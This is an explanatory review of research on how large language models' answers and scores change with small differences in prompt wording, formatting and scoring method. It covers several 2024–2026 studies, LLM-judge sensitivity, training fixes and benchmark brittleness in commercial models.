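If the gradient has length 0.05 and the vectors are 10 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.5, which changes the probability by at most a factor of 1.65. If the vectors are 70 apart, the log probability can change by at most 3.5, and the probability by at most a factor of 33.

Liu and Chu calculated this bound for 11 small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive because the models don't cluster prompts that mean the same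 thing.

The bound is most informative when it is small and the vectors are close together, because the log probability then has little room to change. A large bound is much weaker evidence, because the first-order change is zero if the vector moves at right angles to the gradient, however far it moves. The linear approximation can also fail over long distances, so the true change may exceed the bound. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. A distance of 70 is not obviously short enough for it to hold, so the rising bound is compatible with prompt sensitivity but does not explain it.

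Their intervention is better evidence. At a chosen layer, they replaced the internal vector for one prompt with the vector for the other and let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the model, and to 0.73 at three-quarters. Those differences correspond to probability ratios of about 12, 5 and 2. Replacing the model's entire internal state would have eliminated the difference, so some of it must come from elsewhere, presumably from the vectors at earlier positions, which later layers can still use.

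Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure based on right and wrong answers. For each question, the score is the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If nine of 12 prompts give the right answer, the score is 27 of 66 pairs, or 0.41. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had higher scores. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong, but they plot it without giving a coefficient. The evidence is weak because each family has only two or three models, and any two points lie on a straight line.

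A large change in log probability can also leave the answer unchanged. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a single letter is a much less natural continuation. Leaving out "Answer:" could make all four letters less probable without changing their order. This may partly explain why, in nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in a token's raw score than the question did.

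### What 50 open models have in common

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for instability in how a model combines the words of a question. They start from v, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer, and recalculate it with different words masked. The interaction between two words is the part of the score that appears only when both are present:

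I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. With invented scores of 2.0 for both words, 0.3 for "green" alone, 0.4 for "hand" alone and 0.1 for neither, the interaction is 1.4. The same method works for larger groups of words, but the number of model runs doubles with each added word, so a 13-word question needs 8,192 runs.

Qin and colleagues then changed minor details of the template, such as letter case and separators, and measured how much each important interaction changed. With I for the interaction under one template and I′ under the other, the relative change is

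|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

Their metric averages this over interactions, questions and pairs of templates, and ranges from 0 (no change) to 2. Any interaction that changes sign contributes exactly 2, however small the change, so the metric can be high even when the answers are fairly stable. In their examples, most of the important interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

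The 50 open models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, and no family was consistently best. Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- **Further training.** Almost all instruction-trained and chat models were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- **Size.** Within a series, larger models were less sensitive.
- **Dense architecture.** Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token, were more sensitive than dense models, which use all their parameters every time. The gap remained between models with similar numbers of active parameters. Qin and colleagues suspect that a change of format sends the same question through different sub-networks.
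- **Worked examples.** Adding them lowered sensitivity, and for most models the first example made the largest difference.

All four mainly stabilised interactions between a few words. Interactions between many words were the least stable to begin with and hardly improved. The same patterns appeared on open-ended tasks and with paraphrases.

The separator study shows less of an advantage for larger models. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger spread than Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA and only a slightly smaller one on MMLU. This may still be compatible with the earlier finding on size, because the two studies measure different things. Qin and colleagues average changes inside the model over a few ordinary templates, while Su and colleagues take the gap between the best and worst of 30 separators. A larger model could be steadier with most formats and still fail badly with one. The separator study also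 shows a limit to the benefit of worked examples, since they add a formatting choice that can go wrong.

### How a near-tie becomes a different summary

A small change in probability affects the output only if another token is close behind. Suppose a model is summarising the Manchester City match report and has written "Manchester City". These are invented probabilities for the next token before and after a formatting change:

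| Next token | Original format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| came | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| beat | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| all others | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each log probability has changed by less than 0.06, but greedy decoding now picks "beat" instead of "came". More generally, "beat" overtakes "came" when

change in log P(beat) − change in log P(came) > original log P(came) − original log P(beat)

The right-hand side is 0.06 here. If the original probabilities had been 0.90 and 0.05, it would have been 2.89, and the same small shift would have made no difference.

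The original format might then lead to "Manchester City came from behind to beat United 3-1 at home", and the new one to "Manchester City beat Manchester United 3-1 in the derby". Against the ten words quoted earlier from the reference, "Manchester City came from behind to beat Manchester United 3-1", the ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.86 for the first sentence and 0.63 for the second. Both are correct, but the second scores lower because it leaves out the comeback. The phrase "came from behind" would be awkward to fit in after "Manchester City beat".

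A long output has many points where this can happen. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a one-letter answer would change 1% of the time, but a 60-token summary would change somewhere about 45% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). In real outputs the chance varies by token, because near-ties are common where several phrasings would work and rare in the middle of a name. A model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a letter also has many chances to diverge.

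Long outputs change more often than short ones, but the changes are often less serious. One different word slightly lowers a summary's ROUGE score, while changing a correct B to C loses all the credit for a multiple-choice item. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, points out that scoring a fixed answer hides how differences build up in generated text. In this kind of scoring, the evaluator gives the model the correct preceding words at every step, so an early difference cannot affect later ones.

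### Training models to ignore wording

Developers can try to make a model's probabilities depend less on the prompt's form. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on prompts with randomly varied separators and found no consistent improvement. There was little room for improvement, because after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the model's accuracy on MMLU varied only from 57.0% to 58.1% across the 30 separators. Without the same test before fine-tuning, it is unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the sensitivity to separators or the model had little to begin with.

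Sadrieh's master's thesis at the University of Potsdam goes further and changes how a model learns from several wordings of the same example. In training, the gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each of the model's weights. Standard training on several wordings averages their gradients. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Sadrieh found that at least two wordings had gradients in opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and that averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

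Two new methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, reduce this cancellation. Prompt-TIES works in three steps:

1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the gradient values to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values across wordings and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values with that sign.

Suppose a weight has values of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 under three wordings, all large enough to be kept in the first step. Their plain average is +0.2. Their total is positive, so Prompt-TIES leaves out the negative value and averages the other two, which gives +0.45. Prompt-DARE differs only in the first step, where it drops a random 20% of the values and scales up the rest to compensate.

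Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, scoring the generated answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference. The main robustness metric is the variance of an example's score across wordings. Since a model that always fails has zero variance, Sadrieh counted only the examples that a model could solve with at least one wording. On average, 54% of the gap between an example's scores with its best and worst wordings came from different wordings suiting different examples, rather than from some wordings being better across all examples. Choosing one good template would therefore leave much of the gap.

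The new methods nearly halved this variance with little loss of accuracy, but only in the models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, whose weights Sadrieh retrained in full. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Sadrieh trained a small set of added weights instead and does not claim the same gain. Mixing several wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance. Two older methods, which add a penalty when the model's outputs or internal vectors differ between wordings, also did not reliably reduce it.

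Keeping a separate gradient for each wording multiplies gradient memory by the number of wordings, which was between 4 and 15 per dataset before filtering. Sadrieh split this load across processors. A training run with several wordings took six to ten hours, on one Nvidia H100 for the small models and on four for the larger ones. The method also requires access to the weights, so evaluators cannot use it on commercial models they can reach only through an API.

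## Whether the scoring method creates the variation

Retraining a model to ignore prompt wording helps only if the model causes the variation. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the variation comes from the scoring. A model may give the same correct answer under every prompt but in different forms, only some of which the scoring rule counts as correct.

### Right answers in the wrong form

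Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Of their six benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice. In the other three, the model writes its own answer. NarrativeQA has questions about long stories, MATH has competition problems, and SimpleQA has short factual questions. GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to produce 12 templates, which the multiple-choice benchmarks shared.

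They scored the models in two ways. The first was each benchmark's usual method: log-likelihood scoring for multiple choice, word overlap with the reference for NarrativeQA, and a rule-based checker for MATH. (SimpleQA has no such method.) The second was an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

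Five of the 12 templates ask for a set phrase before the choice, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this example will start with "I", but log-likelihood scoring still compares the probabilities of the multiple-choice options. If the evaluator compares the letters A to D at a point where none of them is likely to come next, the most probable letter may differ from the one the model would have gone on to write.

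Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, told four chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then measured how often the most probable first letter differed from the answer in the text. The two disagreed 10% of the time for Mistral-7B and 57% of the time for Gemma-7B, which usually started its replies with "Answer:". Gemma's accuracy was 30% when scored by first letter and 51% when scored by written answer. When Wang and colleagues introduced typos or reordered the options, the written answers still changed, but less than the first-letter ones for every model except Mistral.

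Word overlap can also miss correct answers. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the F1 is only 0.5.

The table shows how closely model rankings from different templates agreed in Hua and colleagues' experiment. Each number is Spearman's rho averaged over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
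| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

For the multiple-choice benchmarks, "same models" means the four open models, since only they have log-likelihood scores. The NarrativeQA comparison includes only Llama-3.1 and the three commercial models because the stories are long.

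The scores also became much steadier. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Guessing would get about 25%, and 0.28 is close to the largest standard deviation possible for that range (0.325), so most of the scores were probably near one end or the other. Log-likelihood scoring therefore seems to work with some templates and fail with others. An older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.14 under log-likelihood scoring and 0.02 under the judge, so the improvement isn't just due to newer models being more robust.

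MATH was stable either way because its rule-based checker simplifies mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent, so it can accept 1/2 when the reference is 0.5. An evaluator therefore doesn't necessarily need an LLM judge, as long as the scoring method accepts a correct answer in whatever form the model gives it.

Vague prompts may be another source of avoidable variation. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and listed the possible labels, scoring the models by label probabilities. Clear instructions often help, but they don't reliably remove the variation. On MMLU, they cut the standard deviation of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 14.4 points to 0.6, but on a sentiment task, Llama-3.2-3B's standard deviation rose from 5.1 points to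 11.9.

### What remains after better scoring

The last column of the table makes the judge look better than it should. On ARC-Challenge, the three commercial models scored well above the four open ones, so they would take the top three places with almost any template. If they always held those places in the same order and the four open models came in a random order each time, the average rho for all seven would still be 0.82. Comparing the first two columns is fairer. The judge still does much better there, but rho on GPQA reaches only 0.50.

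With only four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers rho from 1 to 0.8, so the 0.92 on ARC-Challenge is about what would result if three of the 12 templates swapped one pair and the others all agreed. Llama-3.1 and Ministral are the likely pair, since their average accuracies were 82.6% and 83.5%, with standard deviations of about one point. Near-ties may also explain the lower figure for GPQA, a hard test on which the small models may have had similar scores.

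A more serious objection is that averages can hide changes in individual answers. The best evidence on this comes from Hua and colleagues, who had people check the judge's decisions. For each benchmark, three students graded the 600 answers that one model gave to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions on which the 12 answers were all correct or all wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same outcome under all 12 templates |
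|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | – | 73% |

On the other 27% of questions, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Strict scoring can't be the cause, because people graded these answers. The model ranking on MATH is nearly constant, yet answers to almost a third of its questions flipped between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues take the same figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is hard to accept for GPQA, where answers to nearly half of the questions flipped.

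However, the 27% includes every question that flipped across the 12 templates, so it overstates how often two templates typically disagree. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of producing an unusual outcome, about 27% of questions would show at least one. On MATH, wording isn't responsible for all the flips, because the worked examples also changed. Its 12 prompts contain only eight distinct wordings.

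Some of the paper's figures conflict. Its text gives the range of Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge under the judge as 0.17, which is incompatible with a standard deviation of 0.005. For 12 scores that span 0.17, the standard deviation is smallest when one score is at each end and the other ten are exactly in the middle:

√(2 × 0.085² / 12) ≈ 0.035

That is seven times the reported value. The paper's tables give 0.0046 with Gemini as the judge and 0.0048 with GPT-4o-mini, so the true range was probably no more than about two points. The text also gives the NarrativeQA correlation as 0.40, but the table lists it as 0.59. The tables are the safer source for both figures.

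Other work with more flexible scoring has also found flips. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PromptSensiScore, the measure of flips that Liu and Chu compared with their bound. The researchers used Llama-3-70B to extract the final answers on MATH, so that unusual formats wouldn't count as errors, and still found some sensitivity in all eight open models they tested. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark that runs the model's code against tests, GPT-4o had a PromptSensiScore of 0.15 across 12 prompts, which means that two randomly chosen prompts would give different outcomes on 15% of the problems. A program that passes its tests counts as correct however the model writes it, so rigid answer matching is an unlikely explanation for these flips.

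The artefact argument therefore works well for averages on multiple-choice tests, especially with log-likelihood scoring. It could also explain part of the spread in Mizrahi and colleagues' BIG-bench results, but it does not show that a model will answer a particular question the same way when someone rewords it.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Hua and colleagues varied the models' prompts but kept the judge's instructions fixed for each benchmark, so their results don't show how much the wording of those instructions matters.

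Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge changed every model's average accuracy by no more than one point. But the standard deviation of Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.020 to 0.005. Both judges scored the same answers, so most of the apparent variation in this one model's score came from the judge.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only the wording of the judge's prompt changes. They took judging prompts from existing evaluations and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. The wordings include "Is the response understandable?" and a question about whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models, including GPT-4o, Kimi-K2.5 and Llama 3.3, then judged the same material with each wording, at a temperature close to zero to limit randomness. The experiment covered 33 combinations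 of dataset and criterion.

They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each accept 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

When the judges ran five times with an unchanged prompt, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40. (The paper's text puts this at 0.24, but its results by criterion average 0.40.)

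| What the judge rates | Scale | Kappa across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 1–5 | 0.47 |
| How much of a reference's content an answer conveys | 1–5 | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply in a dialogue is interesting | Yes/no | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply in a dialogue is understandable | Yes/no | 0.31 |
| Overall quality of a response | 1–10 | 0.28 |

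Ten human annotators given the same varied instructions reached 0.80, so the judges were much more sensitive to wording than people were.

Part of the drop may come from prompts that are not quite equivalent. People who rated whether pairs of prompts required the same task gave an average score of 76 out of 100. One version of the content prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, while another explains all five points, which gives the judge extra guidance. Fleiss' kappa also gives a change from 4 to 5 the same weight as a change from 1 to 5.

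Individual ratings changed far more than their overall agreement with human ratings did. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording raised the correlation with those ratings by at most 0.02 over the original wording.

The effect on rankings depended heavily on the task. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with each of the five wordings. The order never changed on one set of everyday dialogues, but on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, the average Kendall's tau was only 0.18. GPT-4o ranked between first and third there, and Qwen3.6-Plus between first and fourth. This result is some evidence against the idea that a judge solves the problem, because SQuAD has reference answers to check against. However, the judge rated correctness from 1 to 5 instead of deciding whether two answers matched. Each ranking also used only 100 items, so near-ties between good models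 may explain some of the reversals.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated wording from randomness more carefully. They asked 25 judges to decide each of 880 items under two wordings, and also repeated the prompts unchanged. Their measure is

Δ = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical runs

If a judge gives the same verdict on 90% of items after rewording and on 98% after a plain repeat, Δ is −8 points. The average loss was 18 points for rating the coherence of summaries, 6 for checking facts, 5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. These averages exclude any judge that gave different verdicts on more than 10% of plain repeats, because its agreement starts lower and has less room to fall, which can make it look more robust than it is.

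The coherence task used a five-point scale, while the other tasks offered two options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 18 points to 7. The finer scale therefore accounted for more than half of the loss. Evaluators who need only a yes-or-no judgment should use a two-option scale.

Two smaller studies differ on how serious the problem seems. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. However, the answers were deliberately similar in quality, and 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority even when the prompt stayed the same. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that one judge, Qwen3.5-397B, gave the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations after a change to its output format and an instruction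 to reason first. It agreed with other judge models on only 77% to 90% of the same conversations.

### Combining several judging prompts

An obvious remedy is to run several wordings and combine the results. Subasic and colleagues compared ways of doing this by their correlation with human ratings:

| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five | Majority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
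| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

"Majority only" uses a rating if at least three of the five prompts agree on it. It has the highest correlations, but it leaves out the items with no majority, which are probably the hardest to judge. These were 41% of items on tasks with more than two possible ratings. Averaging keeps every item and still improves on the original prompt, so it is the fairer comparison. But the gain may not come from the different wordings, since Subasic and colleagues did not test whether five samples from one prompt would help as much.

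To avoid running all five prompts every time, they trained a small classifier to predict whether the first rating would match the majority, and ran the other four only when it predicted a mismatch. This method cut the average number of calls from five to about two and reproduced 86% of the decisions made by aggregating all five ratings.

### When there is no right answer to check

Judging was easy on most benchmarks in *Flaw or Artifact?*, because the judge only had to compare a short answer with a known one. On ARC-Challenge, the kappa between its decisions and the students' majority verdicts was 0.98. On NarrativeQA, where answers can take many forms, kappa fell to 0.67. The students agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.69.

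Zhuo and colleagues looked at tasks that are more open still. They had two versions of GPT-4 reword the questions in AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two collections of varied user requests with no single correct response. Five open models answered the original and both new versions. A GPT-4 judge compared each response with one from a fixed reference model and gave it a score between 0 and 1. On such tasks, the PromptSensiScore is the average difference in score between two versions of a request:

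| | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, reworded request | 0.013–0.036 | 0.249–0.266 |
| Llama-3-8B against Llama-3-70B | 0.167 | 0.275 |

On Arena Hard, rewording the request changed a response's score almost as much as switching between a small model and one nearly nine times its size. The judge could give only five verdicts, which Zhuo and colleagues converted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a difference of 0.25 is a single step. They also had no repeat runs with the same request and response, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the judge giving different verdicts on the same input. This randomness could also raise the measured difference between the two models. AlpacaEval scores were much less sensitive to rewording, but they are not directly comparable because AlpacaEval uses a different reference model and scoring method.

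Summaries have the same problem. One summary of the Manchester City match report might lead with the comeback and another with the goalscorers, and both could be accurate. A judge can check each claim against the article, but it has no answer key for which facts to include or how well the text should flow. It has to rate those qualities, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found that wording had its largest effect on ratings of summaries. Only six of their 25 judges gave the same coherence rating as the human experts on at least 40% of summaries, while a judge that always answered "4" would have matched the experts on 35%. Giving the judge a reference summary makes the comparison more concrete, but a low score may then mean only that the candidate made different, equally reasonable choices about what to include.

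## How sensitive recent commercial models are

Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old, so the results may not apply to large commercial models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from the second half of 2025, and six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. (Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.) All eight answered six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA, first in their original form and then with 15 small changes.

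### Fifteen changes of four kinds

Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instruction and left the test items alone. Most of the changes in Brittlebench are to the question itself:

- **Word-level noise** covers typos, missing stop words (such as "of" and "the"), split words, merged words, and extra spaces around punctuation or elsewhere in the text.
- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
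- **Augmentation** adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing** replaces words, rearranges the sentence or rewords it freely. GPT-4o wrote these versions.

Only paraphrasing is rewording in the ordinary sense. The default settings give each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than careless typing produces. A model could do badly on such text and still handle a normal rewording well.

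Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check the four riskiest kinds of noise (typos, missing stop words, splits and merges), with 100 examples of each per benchmark. GPT-5 flagged 5 of the 2,400 examples (0.2%), including a split in the phrase "greater than" and the loss of a small word that related two quantities.

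That figure is probably too favourable. Three experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 hardly ever reported a problem, nearly all the disagreements must be cases where the experts did, which suggests that they saw lost information in roughly 6% of questions. If a model that normally scores 79% could only guess among four options on those questions, it would lose about three points:

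0.06 × (0.79 − 0.25) ≈ 0.03

Some of the damage from word-level noise may therefore come from questions that nobody could answer reliably. Annotators checked the paraphrases separately, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so the paraphrasing results are easier to trust.

### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

A model's answers vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the same question gets a right answer in one form and a wrong answer in another. Brittlebench separates the two. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let pᵢ be the share of prompt versions under which the model answers item i correctly. Then

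total variance of Y = variance of pᵢ across items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here is an invented example with four items, each under four wordings:

| Item | Correct answers | pᵢ | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

Nine of the 16 answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The average of the last column is 0.109, which is the prompt part. The remaining 0.137 comes from differences in difficulty between items. Brittleness is the prompt part as a share of the total:

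0.109 / 0.246 ≈ 44%

Items 1 and 2 add nothing to the prompt part, because the wording never changes their outcomes. The PromptSensiScore is the share of prompt pairs that give different outcomes. With n prompts, the prompt part equals the PromptSensiScore times (n − 1)/(2n), which is about half the score when n is large.

By this measure, prompt changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Prompt changes accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty accounted for a larger share on the other four benchmarks.

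These percentages are easy to misread because brittleness is a share, not an amount. Suppose a model answers every item correctly under nine of ten wordings, but the wording that fails differs between items. Its accuracy could be 90% under every wording, yet its brittleness would be 100%, because no item is consistently harder than another. A model that fails the same half of the items under every wording would have a brittleness of zero. The share also depends on which changes the evaluators choose, since harsher changes raise the part due to the prompt. Evaluators can use brittleness to compare models that faced the same 15 changes, but it is not a fixed property of any model.

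A full decomposition would have a third term for differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, but Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. They set Claude Opus 4.5 to a temperature of zero and assume that this term is negligible. Any remaining randomness also inflates the prompt part, so they describe that part as an upper bound on the effect of the changes.

### What each kind of change costs

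The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the prompts contained no worked examples. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the original questions and GPT-5 scored 74.0%.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level noise | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.08–9.42 |
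| Padding | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.41–21.61 |
| Augmentation | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.79–14.78 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0–1.18 |

Comparing only the worst version of each kind of change makes paraphrasing look less harmful relative to word-level noise, because paraphrasing has three versions and noise has six. Averaging over the versions is fairer. Claude Opus 4.5 loses an average of 3.2 points from noise and 0.1 from paraphrasing, while GPT-5 loses 5.5 from noise and 5.0 from paraphrasing.

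A loss of 0.38 points is too small to attribute to wording. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on exam questions about Scrum, a project management method, and found that scores differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points between repeated runs of the same prompts. GPT-5's loss of 5.66 points is well outside that range.

GPT-5's results are also odd because very different changes lowered its score by similar amounts. It lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points on ten of the 12 changes other than padding, whether they added a persona, split words or rearranged a sentence. It lost 3.7 points even when the change was extra spaces around punctuation, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.2 and no open model lost more than 1.1. Padding made almost no difference to GPT-5's score. The similar losses suggest a common cause, perhaps a difference in settings between batches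 of runs, but Romanou and colleagues do not explain the pattern. If a common cause lowered the score by about four points each time, paraphrasing itself would account for only about one.

GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing also varied greatly between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval was 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5 and 0 to 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

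The "~21%" loss in the paper's abstract is for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, when quotation marks surrounded the text. Some pairs of changes caused even larger losses, lowering Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by about 45 points. The loss depended on which change came first.

### Answers the script could not read

These models wrote out their answers, so the losses cannot be explained by the mismatch Wang and colleagues found between first-letter probabilities and written answers. But the scoring still depended on format, because the model could reason freely but then had to put its chosen letter inside a tag, and the script read only the tag.

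Llama-3.1-8B probably broke this rule often. It scored 22% with quotation marks around the text and 11% with worked examples as well. Guessing would score roughly 20% to 25% if every answer were a readable letter, so much of the loss may come from failing to follow the answer format rather than from not knowing the answer. That failure still matters to anyone building software on the model.

A second analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 left out questions where the script couldn't extract an answer. Accuracy on the original questions was 92%, compared with 79% in the main results. Typos, missing stop words and extra spaces between words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, rather than 5.1. Excluding questions without a readable answer may account for part of both differences. However, the second analysis also seems to pool all the questions, which would give the largest benchmark the most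 weight, while the main results count each benchmark equally.

The purpose of that second analysis was to test whether written-out reasoning makes a model less sensitive. It made little difference:

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original questions | Altered questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

Reasoning improved accuracy more clearly than it improved stability. It corrected 3,413 answers that were wrong without it and spoiled 1,454 that were right.

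Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning can't compensate for the noise because the noise damages the reasoning too. They had GPT-5 rate the reasoning from 0 to 100, and the ratings were about two points lower on altered questions. Correct answers also tended to have better-rated reasoning, but this is weak support because GPT-5's prompt included the correct answer, so it could have marked down any reasoning that led to a different one.

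Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save compute, so it would probably score higher with more reasoning. The experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 gives little reason to expect that more reasoning would remove GPT-5's sensitivity, but it covers only one model and three kinds of noise.

### How often the order changes

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes any difference in order, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, for example, were less than two points apart on average.

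The rank correlations are more informative. With six models, swapping two adjacent models lowers Spearman's rho from 1 to 0.94, and two separate swaps lower it to 0.89. Without worked examples, the average rho between the original ranking and the ranking after paraphrasing was 0.84 to 0.89, depending on the type of paraphrase, which is equivalent to two or three such swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the order far more, with a rho of 0.63 to 0.67. Worked examples made the rankings more stable under every change except padding with spaces.

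The 63% does not include the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher average than GPT-5 on the original questions and under each of the 15 changes. GPT-5 would come out ahead only if the two models were tested on different versions, for example if GPT-5 got the padding it scored highest with (74.8%) and Claude Opus 4.5 got stray sequences of spaces (72.2%).

### Synonyms and sentence structure

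*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, seems at first to contradict the small effect of paraphrasing on most models. It tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and many open models, on three benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the test items in two ways. For the lexical version, it replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a grammar parser identified possible changes in sentence structure, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and Llama made one of them.

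On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure. But in Brittlebench, synonyms lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.08 points, and none of the open models lost more than 0.83.

The quality of the synonyms probably explains much of the difference. The correct answer to one MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", which became "Ladder of necessities" in the lexical version. Maslow's theory has a fixed name, so the new version also tests whether the model can recognise a garbled term. Kostić and colleagues prompted Llama to preserve specialist terminology, but they do not report having people check the results.

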